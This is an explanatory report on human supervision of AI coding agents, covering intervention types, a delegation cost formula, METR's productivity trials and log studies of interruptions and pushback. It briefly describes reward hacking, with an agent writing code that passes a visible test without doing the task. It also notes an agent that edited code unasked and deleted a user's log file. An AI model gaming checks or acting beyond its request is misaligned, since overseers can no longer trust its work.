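# How much human supervision AI agents still need, in coding and office work, and whether teams of agents do better

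## What it means to supervise an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that combines a large language model with tools to carry out a task over many steps. It can read and edit files, run commands and open websites without a person typing each step. Programmers took up agents first, and office workers are following. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions taken by its customers' agents, and no other field for more than a few percent.

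Supervising an agent means giving it the task, approving or watching some of its steps, checking what it delivers and correcting it where necessary. This takes time, and an hour of unattended work by an agent may take a person another hour to check. Whether agents are worth using depends on how much of this human work remains, and researchers have not settled whether it shrinks or grows when several agents share a job. The answers change with the models, so a finding from the summer of 2025 may not hold for the agents of late 2026.

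### From assistant to agent to several agents

Suppose a web shop shows each customer a list of past orders, and the owner wants a button that downloads the list as a spreadsheet. A developer without AI might spend two hours finding the code behind the orders page, working out how it reads the database, writing the export, trying it in a browser and adding a test (a short program that automatically checks whether the export works).

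An *assistant* is an AI tool that suggests or answers while a person does the work step by step. For example, the developer types the first line of the export and the tool suggests the next ten, or the developer pastes an error message into a chat window and gets an explanation. The developer sees each suggestion before it enters the code, though people do not always read what they accept.

An *agent* gets the whole job in one message. It searches the project for the orders page, edits four files, runs the tests, fixes the cause of a failure and stops with a short summary. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) made the same distinction when they chose developers to interview for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They counted a program as an agent if it plans and acts by itself, with tools, toward a user's goal, and excluded programs that only complete code.

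A *turn* is the work an agent does from a user's message until it stops, and a *session* is a whole conversation of one or more turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to around ten agent actions on average, sometimes over a hundred. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. In the web shop, the developer would decide that cancelled orders belong in the file, and the agent would decide which files to change. The finished work often arrives as a *pull request*, a set of code changes submitted for review before it is added to the main code.

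With several agents, a *main agent* hands out parts of the job. One *subagent* writes the database query, another builds the button, another writes the tests, and each reports back. Every agent works from its own *context*, the text it has in view when it decides its next step. The button subagent therefore has no information about the date format in the query unless another agent passes it on. Any arrangement in which several agents share one task, with or without a main agent, is called a *multi-agent workflow*. *Delegation* covers both a person handing a task to an agent and an agent handing one to another agent, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats both within a single framework.

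This last change is recent. In February 2026 Anthropic noted that many of the most sophisticated agents of the year before had worked in a single conversational thread, while multi-agent systems now ran for hours. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who log their work publicly. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent, so developers who believe they are using one agent are often using more than one.

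### Four arrangements

Any claim that agents save work is a comparison between two of these:

1. a developer without AI;
2. a developer working step by step with one assistant;
3. a developer who delegates to one agent and checks the result;
4. a person directing several agents.

The further down the list, the less the person knows about the work. Someone who wrote the export code knows why each line is there, while someone who delegated it has to read the code to find out. Someone directing several agents may start from a main agent's summary of what its subagents reported.

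Many experiments compare one agent with several agents on the same tasks, with no person involved, so they don't test whether several agents beat one developer. A team of agents may outscore a single agent and still take more of its user's time than doing the job by hand, and these experiments would not show it. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Position* that research on coding agents generally has this problem, because it measures what agents complete alone and treats harder benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as a stand-in for practical value. They add that developers judge code by reading it, tracing what it does and asking about it, while benchmarks mostly run tests.

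An agent can pass a check, such as a test, without doing the task. This is called *cheating*, or reward hacking. For example, an agent that can read the test for the export, with its three sample orders, could write code that returns only those three lines. Experimenters guard against this by scoring the agent's program with *hidden tests*, which the agent cannot see.

### Where a person can step in

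An *intervention* is anything a person does to change an agent's course, during or after the work. Much of what follows about practice comes from Dhanorkar and colleagues, who interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, and most of the 17 gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the habits they described may not carry over to agents that run for hours.

Supervision starts with **instructions**. The developer can state in the request that the file must include cancelled orders, and can keep a standing file of project rules and a list of things the agent may never delete. Instructions can prevent mistakes that someone has foreseen, but they do little about others, and agents do not follow them reliably. Several of the interviewed developers felt they had little control over what an agent did once it was running.

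Many coding agents can also set out a **plan** before they change anything. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a mode in which the agent reads and plans without editing the source files. A wrong approach is easy to correct at this stage. For example, if the agent plans to build a whole new reports page, the developer can tell it that a button is enough. The developers in the interviews put a lot of effort into plans so that they would have less to check later. Some of them then assumed that the finished work matched the plan, which it may not.

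A **permission prompt** is an agent's request for a person's approval before it takes an action. It suits single steps with visible danger, such as a command that alters the live customer database. But a developer who is asked to approve a one-line edit can hardly judge from it whether the whole export will be correct.

An **interruption** stops the agent in the middle of a turn. For example, a developer might notice that the agent has started rewriting the login page and halt it. This only works if someone is watching, and most of the interviewed developers rarely watched. One found that an agent redirected halfway "doesn't get back on track", and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

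**Pushback** is a message in which a user corrects or rejects the agent's work after a turn, or reports a failure, such as spreadsheet dates appearing as five-digit numbers. It catches problems that show up when someone tries the result. It also adds review work, because the agent may have changed other things while making the repair, so a careful developer reads everything again.

**Code review** means reading and testing a proposed change before accepting it. Suppose the export never checks who is asking for the file, so a customer can download a stranger's orders by changing a number in the web address. The button works in a demonstration, which gives the user no reason to push back, and only someone who reads the code or deliberately tries to break it will find the fault. Reviewers of agents' work face a large volume of code that they did not write, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found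 them skimming it or treating passed tests as a guarantee that it was correct. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, whose most common worry, named by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review.

**After release**, customer complaints and automatic monitoring can reveal errors that every earlier check missed, but only after those errors have reached users. For example, a business customer with 40,000 orders finds that the download never finishes, and the developer withdraws or repairs the feature.

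Few people want to use all of these all the time. Eleven of the 21 users in *Hedwig* preferred to check in at key milestones, and two others preferred to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### Why a count of interventions is not a count of errors

Researchers can count interventions using session records. Users interrupted or pushed back on about half of all turns in the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues examined. This figure is not an error rate, because users can intervene when the agent has made no error and can miss errors it has made.

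Users sometimes intervene when the agent has made no error. Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and some of that must be information the user had not given earlier. In 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help to go on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user changed the requirements mid-task. Baumann and colleagues found that users redirected the goal partway through in 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code and in 8.0% of the others.

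Some errors never prompt a user to correct the agent. A developer who spots a wrong column heading may fix it by hand without mentioning it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They note that their records leave out these repairs, and that small coding mistakes are more likely to go unrecorded this way than broken instructions, which users tend to complain about. Errors that nobody notices also go unrecorded. So when users intervene less, the agent may have improved or the users may have stopped checking its work. The same uncertainty applies to how much code people keep. Baumann and colleagues found that 65% of the agent's lines survived into the saved project where the agent wrote nearly everything, against 56% where person and agent shared the writing. They could not tell whether the gap came from better code or less scrutiny.

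Even the visible cases are hard to count. Tang and colleagues used a language model to pick out episodes in which a developer corrected an agent, then had the model check each one against the evidence. Only 53.9% of the 29,896 candidates passed this check. In one recurring error, the model had flagged an episode based on its own negative assessment of the agent's behavior, although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction.

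### When delegating saves time

A simple rule shows how the costs of supervision fit together. It is an illustration, and no study measured the numbers in it. Delegating a task saves time when

**s + r + p × c < w**

where *s* is the time to specify the task, *r* the time to check the result, *p* the chance that the result needs correction, *c* the time to correct it, and *w* the time the person would need to do the whole task alone.

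For the export button, let *w* be 120 minutes. The developer spends 10 minutes on the request and 25 on checking, and half of the results need a correction that takes 40 minutes. The expected total is 10 + 25 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 minutes, which is less than 120. Delegating would save time even if every result needed correction, because the total would then be 75 minutes.

A smaller job, changing how the orders page displays dates, would take the developer 30 minutes. The request still takes 10 minutes, checking takes 15, and half the results need a 20-minute correction. That makes 10 + 15 + 0.5 × 20 = 35 minutes on average, so the developer loses five minutes by delegating. The agent is no worse at this job than at the larger one, but asking and checking take up 25 of the 30 minutes the developer could have saved. Delegating therefore saves time only if fewer than one result in four needs correction.

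A better agent lowers *p*, but *s* and *r* remain. With a flawless agent, the export would still take 35 minutes of the developer's time, a speedup of at most 3.4 times, and the date change would take 25 minutes instead of 30. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives the same ceiling from a fuller model that also counts the time a worker spends waiting for the agent. The rule here leaves out waiting, assuming the developer does something else meanwhile. With several agents, the same person has to make all the requests and do all the checks, which limits how many agents one person can direct.

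Others have published similar rules. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional tasks, assumed that an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the whole task if it is not good enough, so that *c* equals *w*. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and review took 109. GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced work that beat the expert's 39% of the time, and using it saved time by a factor of only 1.12. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, from the newsletter of the business professor Ethan Mollick, considers a one-hour task with a half-hour check and advises delegating it only if success is very likely. The rule here is slightly more lenient, since with five minutes for the request and a full redo after each failure, that task breaks even when the agent succeeds 58% of the time.

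The rule also leaves out the harm from errors that nobody notices, because *p* includes only corrections that somebody makes. If a developer skips the check on the export, both *r* and *p* become zero, and the total time appears to fall from 55 minutes to 10. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this formally in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, the worker spends effort on a correction only after detecting the error, and the chance of detection rises with the effort put into checking. They show that a worker who is poor at checking can rationally stop checking altogether, which benefits the worker but harms the employer, and that a tiny difference in checking ability can determine whether someone checks at all.

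Lijo proposes counting missed errors separately and calculating how long one could take to fix before it cancels out the time saved. This limit is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. Delegating the export saves 65 minutes. If it also lets one more serious error through in every twenty such jobs, delegating still saves time overall as long as that error takes less than 1,300 minutes, or nearly 22 hours, to fix. A wrong column heading would take far less time than that, but a leak of other customers' orders could easily take more.

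## Trials of developers with and without AI

Once an agent has done a task, nobody can observe how long the developer would have needed alone, so the *w* in the rule above becomes a guess. Researchers can avoid this problem with a randomized trial, in which they collect many tasks, randomly choose which ones the developer does with AI, and compare the average times. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a widely cited trial of this kind in the first half of 2025.

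### The trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and improve). The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, wordier AI code or work split into smaller pieces could not inflate the results, as they could in earlier field experiments that counted lines of code or pull requests.

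When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Without AI, they could not use any generative tools, including those that complete code as they type, but could still use search engines. They finished 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average.

The developers timed themselves, counting both the work before code review and the changes that reviewers asked for. They also recorded their screens, and the researchers labeled 143 hours of recordings by hand to see what the developers were doing. For that analysis, the researchers excluded any task whose reported time differed from the recording by more than 20%. Self-reported time is a weak point, but other ways of measuring time gave a similar result.

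Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by more, 34%, but the AI group had by chance received slightly harder tasks, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts.

With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the time they spent requesting and checking the rest produced no code. Most reported making major changes to the code they did accept.

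Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it where it did not help. They knew their projects very well, which left less time to save, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have. The trial was too small to test these explanations separately with confidence. The researchers found evidence against some easy reasons to dismiss the result, such as outdated models or an unfamiliar editor, and saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

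These results do not show that AI slows developers down in general. The researchers thought the same tools might save a lot of time for people starting small projects or working in unfamiliar code.

### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers did not notice the slowdown. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that takes two hours by hand would take about 143 minutes with AI, but the developer would remember it as taking 96. Outside experts' predictions were further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

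The developers' forecasts tracked actual times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 both with and without AI. They could tell long tasks from short ones but misjudged how AI affected the time a task took. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken that for speed, though the researchers could not establish this.

People now report much larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more *valuable* their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. The difference makes sense if people use AI for things that are quick to make and not very important. Respondents retrospectively estimated their gain in value for March 2025, the period of the METR trial, at 1.3 times.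 However, the trial measured time rather than value, and most of its participants were different people.

These answers may overstate the gains. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. A developer's feeling that delegation helps is therefore weak evidence that it does, even if the tools have improved a great deal since 2025.

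### Handing over a whole issue or working in steps

METR's trial also counted a developer who asked the chat one question the same as one who gave the entire task to the agent. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, studied this difference by watching 19 Microsoft employees use Cursor's agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 33 open issues (reported bugs and requested features) in projects they had already contributed to. Sessions lasted about an hour. Participants abandoned four issues for reasons unrelated to the agent. They solved 16 of the other 29, meaning they were satisfied with the code change, though sometimes they still had tests or configuration to run.

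Some participants gave the agent the full issue description and asked for a solution, which is close to delegation. They succeeded on 38% of these issues. Others divided the issue into smaller jobs, checked each one before asking for the next, and succeeded on 83%. Working in steps took more of the developer's attention, with an average of 11 prompts per issue compared with 7, but it exposed mistakes while they were still small. When a whole-issue attempt failed, the developer had to understand a large, unfamiliar change before repairing it.

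The sample was only 29 issues. In a group of 15, one different outcome changes the success rate by almost seven percentage points, and several issues came from the same person, so they are not independent. Kumar and colleagues ran no statistical tests and warned against generalizing. Still, a few different outcomes would not close a gap of 45 points. A more serious problem is that participants chose their own approach. One of them, who had used Cursor before, trusted the agent with self-contained issues and guided it through those that touched many parts of the code. If others did the same, the whole-issue group had easier work, and the advantage of working in steps is larger than the measured gap. But perhaps only people who understood an issue well could divide it into steps, in which case their knowledge explains part of the gap.

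Participants in the study solved 11 of the 14 issues on which they wrote some code themselves, and 5 of the 15 on which they wrote none. Again, this may be because writing code helps, or because people only bother to write the last few lines when the agent has come close to a solution.

These developers supervised closely, following the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts, whereas most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed later that year rarely watched. They were probably more attentive because they were being observed and most were new to Cursor. They also had some reason to watch, since the agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that did not ask for a code change. In one session, tests that it ran without being asked deleted the log file the developer was reading.

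In this study, people who handed a whole issue to an early-2025 agent often had no acceptable solution within the hour. The study doesn't show which approach was faster, because participants talked aloud as they worked and the researchers did not analyze their times. It also offers no comparison with working without AI, since all participants used it.

### The follow-up trial

In August 2025 METR started a new trial with 10 of its original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Open-source developers increasingly used agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex during 2025. In February 2026 Becker, Rush and colleagues published their estimates in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not trust them. In these estimates, a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

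| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the originals, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. Some people nevertheless announced that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost, a claim that the blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) rightly corrects. The new recruits had a smaller estimated saving, even though they worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, where the first trial suggests savings should be larger. The intervals are so wide that this difference may be due to chance.

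Most of the problems that METR (2026) described make AI look less useful than it is. A growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. These are the people who expect the most from it, so losing them shrinks the measured time saving. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse, although METR thought that rising expectations of AI were the main cause.

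Some developers submitted tasks but left them unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they dropped the tasks that were slowest by hand, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it is, which would also hide some of AI's benefit.

The timing problem could bias the result in either direction. While an agent worked, developers often turned to an unrelated task, and then found it hard to say how long the first one had taken. If an agent takes an hour to return a result, a developer who records the full hour makes it look slow, while one who records only the ten minutes spent typing and reading may leave out time lost in switching between tasks, which makes it look fast. Differences in quality could also bias the result either way. Some developers said that their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many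 tests or how much documentation they wrote. If AI led them to write more tests, comparing times alone understates its benefit, and if it left them with worse code, the comparison overstates it.

Some developers chose different work when they had agents, favoring tasks that agents do well. Measured time savings therefore clearly overstate the value of using agents, because saving a lot of time on a task that hardly needed doing is worth little.

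METR concluded that the true benefit for these developers was probably at least as large as it estimated. It thought the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far off the estimates can be. Based on conversations with participants, METR also judged that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

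METR released its data, so others could check how much the effect varied. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) found a time saving of 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the developer who appeared to benefit most, it was 25%. This fits METR's account, because if developers can partly foresee where AI will help, including the tasks they held back would have raised the average saving. But TFD did not estimate the uncertainty of these figures, and chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimenting, because a higher threshold showed larger differences.

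TFD then estimated what the overall time saving would have been with the missing developers and tasks included. It assumed that half of the developers and tasks had dropped out and that their savings would have been near the top of the observed range, which gives an overall saving of about 20%. TFD calls this estimate rough, and it may also be too low, because it extrapolates from the tasks that developers were willing to submit. A task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without is a saving of 90%, far above anything TFD estimated from the sample.

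### Measurements with the agents of 2026

METR has since tried methods that do not ask anyone to give up AI. In one, it analyzed 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff in January 2026 (METR, 2026). A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI, and METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

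METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit, and they are probably well above the real gain. The model's time estimates were longer than the staff's in most of the 34 cases where staff made their own. For one person, nearly half of the estimated time was for work they would not have done without AI. The method also misses some supervision, because it counts a ten-minute stretch as working time only if the person typed a message to the agent during it. A developer who spends that stretch just reading the agent's code adds nothing to the total. Several staff members were asked to estimate their own speedup, and all gave lower figures than the calculation did. Developers evidently don't always feel faster than measurements show, though the measurement here was itself a model's guess.

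The staff member with the highest ratio also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main agents, while the other six averaged between about 1.1 and 1.5. METR suspects that running agents in parallel increases the gain and that trials that assign tasks one at a time therefore understate it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from one person.

Estimates from a company's output have a similar weakness. Epoch AI, a research group, warns that its figures for the engineering effort behind Codex are an upper limit, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different. METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred from an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic that the company's researchers had become more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree.

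The newest randomized evidence is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026. METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program for training a language model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

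This design avoids many of the follow-up's problems. Everyone does the same task, so nobody can hold back tasks that suit AI, and nobody has to work without it. The pilot also limits each person's active hours and compares what they achieve, so the time they spend elsewhere while an agent runs does not distort the result. But because both groups had AI, the pilot measures only how much a newer model improves on an older one on a single task. It does not show how either compares with a developer working without AI.

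### One developer against delegated agents

No trial described here randomly assigned developers to either do a task by hand or delegate it to a 2026 agent. METR's two trials compared working without AI to working with any tools the developers chose. When AI was allowed, developers used assistants, agents or sometimes no AI. In the first trial, they used no AI in about one in six of the labeled recordings of tasks that allowed it.

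The first trial also asked developers to split up any task longer than two hours. This made the tasks easier to compare but excluded long ones, where delegation is most useful because the time needed to write a request does not grow in proportion to the work. The trial also tested a generation of agents that could not yet finish such tasks alone. In preliminary tests by the same researchers, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but omitted documentation and tests, or broke the project's style rules.

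Even a perfect measurement of time per task would miss some drawbacks of using AI. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user study, reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding, and a developer who understands the code less may have more trouble with later tasks that no trial has timed. Faster individuals also don't necessarily make a faster company. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that gains in coding did not fully carry through to firms' software output.

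METR has considered several ways to fix the comparison, including shorter, better-paid experiments and assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Assigning developers this way would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even more of those who refuse to work without AI would decline to take part. Better agents also make the comparison more expensive. At the first trial's rate of $150 an hour, observing a task that takes two hours with an agent costs $300. If the same task takes 20 hours by hand, observing it without AI costs $3,000, and the researchers still have to find someone willing to do it.

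## How often users interrupt or correct coding agents

Records of ordinary use avoid the expense of such trials because nobody has to do the work by hand. They show how long people leave an agent alone and how often they step in, but not how much time it saves. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026 and from SWE-chat, which researchers at Stanford University compiled and last updated in September 2026.

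### How long users leave Claude Code alone

Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Turn length is a rough measure of independence, because bigger jobs make turns longer, but a better model finishes the same job sooner, and subagents working in parallel shorten it further.

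Claude Code users must approve each action unless they switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

People who automatically approve more of an agent's actions also interrupt it more. Automatic approval can lead to interruptions because it removes the prompts where users could refuse an action. In the web shop, a newcomer sees a prompt about editing the login page and refuses it. An experienced user gets no prompt and has to stop the agent after noticing the edit in progress.

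Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that experienced users actively monitor their agents. That is plausible, but as Anthropic acknowledges, they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The pattern may also reflect selection. The study followed people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked this way from the start. It's unclear from the records whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns that nobody interrupted.

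People also supervise individual steps less often as tasks get harder. Approving each step is hardly practical when a task has hundreds of them. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes mislabeled them as involving a person.

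### Corrections after the agent stops

Anthropic's study counted interruptions but not pushback, so it missed most of users' corrections. In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%. These rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, even as new models came out, and were similar whether the agent wrote nearly all of the code or shared the writing with a person. Pushback was most common, at 74% of prompts, in work on the visible parts of websites and apps and in one group of version-control problems, most of which came from a single project.

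A language model labeled the prompts. On 100 prompts that the researchers had labeled by hand, it agreed with them 79 times on whether the user was pushing back. The label also covers users who changed their requirements. The share of turns with pushback could therefore be off by several points, but it would have to be ten times too high to match the rate of interruptions.

Interruptions often came just as the agent finished planning. The step in which Claude Code presents a plan and asks to go ahead made up 0.1% of all agent actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption.

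The two sources cover very different users. The almost 18,000 sessions in SWE-chat come from only 589 users, all of whom installed a logging tool made by the company Entire. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. The data include no private company code and omit sessions in which the developer discarded everything the agent did. Anthropic's study covers everyone who used Claude Code interactively, a much broader group, but only one company's product. For privacy reasons, its researchers could not read the sessions and relied on a model's classifications. Outsiders can reanalyze SWE-chat but not Anthropic's data.

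These differences may explain why some of the results don't match. The median turn in SWE-chat lasted about 20 seconds, less than half of Anthropic's figure, but its 99.9th percentile was longer than Anthropic's, at 55 minutes. Although SWE-chat's users are early adopters of a specialized developer tool, they interrupted about as rarely as Anthropic's beginners.

### Whether agents ask before users have to step in

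Agents can avoid some corrections by asking questions at the right moment. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In Baumann and colleagues' data, however, users interrupted more often than Claude Code asked, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns compared with 3.0% to 3.2%, depending on who wrote the code.

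The two studies probably counted different things. Anthropic had a model read completed turns and classify why Claude had stopped. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to ask for diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to request a password or other access in 12%, and to ask for approval in 11%. Baumann and colleagues illustrate clarification with a tool that Claude Code uses to present questions with ready-made answers. If they counted only uses of this tool, they missed questions that the agent asked at the end of an ordinary reply.

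How often agents ask questions also depends on the task. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written, but in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. A collection with many requests for explanations will therefore have a lower rate of questions, even if the agent behaves the same way on each kind of task.

The disagreement matters less because both studies compare questions with interruptions, which are rarer than corrections. Even if the agents in SWE-chat actually asked questions three times as often, at a rate of about 9%, users would still correct the agent after a turn five times as often as it asked. More questions would not necessarily help, because Claude may ask unnecessary ones or stop at the wrong moments, as Anthropic points out.

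### Why a session full of corrections can succeed

Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50, even though users pushed back on nearly half of all turns. Sessions average about 13 prompts, so at the rate found for Claude Code, users interrupt or correct the agent around six times per session. A session with that many corrections can still succeed if, for example, the last one produces a working export button, and the researchers told the model to give the ending a lot of weight.

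A score of 50 is also a low standard, since sessions can score from 50 to 69 even when a significant part of the task is incomplete or the solution has a known defect. The missing sessions raise the ratings further. The average score was 73.2, but if a fifth of all sessions went unrecorded because developers abandoned them, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6.

The ratings don't record how long corrections take, which is what matters most about them to the developer. Six quick remarks about column headings can result in the same score as six failed attempts to repair a download.

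### Code written almost wholly by agents

Of the lines that agents wrote in SWE-chat, 59.4% survived into *commits*, the saved versions of a project. Users deleted about 30%, and the agents rewrote most of the rest. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, and in 92 the code did not reappear in any form. Some deletions are a normal part of programming and don't mean the agent failed, as when a developer has it try two designs for an export feature and keeps one.

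Survival was 44.3% in the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026. The increase since then may not be due to better agents alone, because the data also changed. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

Developers increasingly let the agent write nearly all the code. Baumann and colleagues call sessions *vibe coding* when the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines. These sessions rose from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% in the most recent months. The table compares them with sessions in which the developer and the agent both wrote code, and with sessions in which the agent only helped in other ways, such as explaining code.

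| | Agent wrote at least 99% | Both wrote code | Person wrote all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of model use per 100 committed lines | $2.71 | $0.92 | $1.33 |
| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 10.7 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 7.6 minutes |
| Security warnings introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Baumann and colleagues conclude that vibe coding is costly and slow, but the first two rows are weak evidence for this. Their figures are calculated using all committed lines, including those that people wrote. In the last column, users paid $1.33 per 100 committed lines, though the agent wrote none of them. Counting people's lines also makes the agent look cheaper in shared sessions. If it wrote half the committed lines in those sessions, its cost would be $1.84 per 100 lines it wrote, and most of the gap with vibe coding would disappear. The time figures leave out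 any coding that people did before or after the session, which is likely to matter most where they wrote much of the code.

The difference in cost is also small compared with a developer's pay. METR paid developers $150 an hour in its first trial, and at that rate the extra $1.79 per 100 lines would pay for 43 seconds of work. Vibe coding would be worth the extra cost if it saved a minute of the developer's time per 100 lines, but we can't tell from the records whether it does.

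Semgrep, a program that scans code for known risky patterns, found one new warning in about every 2,100 lines of vibe-coded commits, compared with one in 6,700 where people and agents both wrote code and one in 8,300 where people wrote everything. Fewer people may be reading vibe-coded commits closely, or those who leave all the writing to an agent may know or care less about security.

Not every warning marks a serious security hole. A third of all the warnings were about automatic builds that refer to outside code by a version label, which someone could later attach to different code. The comparison may also be uneven. The rate over all commits was 0.13, barely above the rate for code written by people. If this average covers the same commits, vibe-coded ones can have contributed only a few percent of the lines, so the other commits must have been much larger. Large commits often include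 copied or automatically generated files, which would lower the number of warnings per line. Semgrep would also probably miss the worst flaw in the export button, which is that nothing checks who is asking for the file, because recognizing that flaw depends on knowing what the shop's customers should be allowed to see.

### Who gets more from an agent

The same agent does much better for some people than for others. For its expertise study, Anthropic had Claude rate how well each user understood the task, from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. It did not depend on programming skill, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert at that task.

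A message from an expert typically set off 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice. Much of this difference comes from the kinds of work experts do and the models they use. Once Anthropic controlled for these and other factors, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions, which compounds to only about 1.4 times as many for an expert as for a novice.

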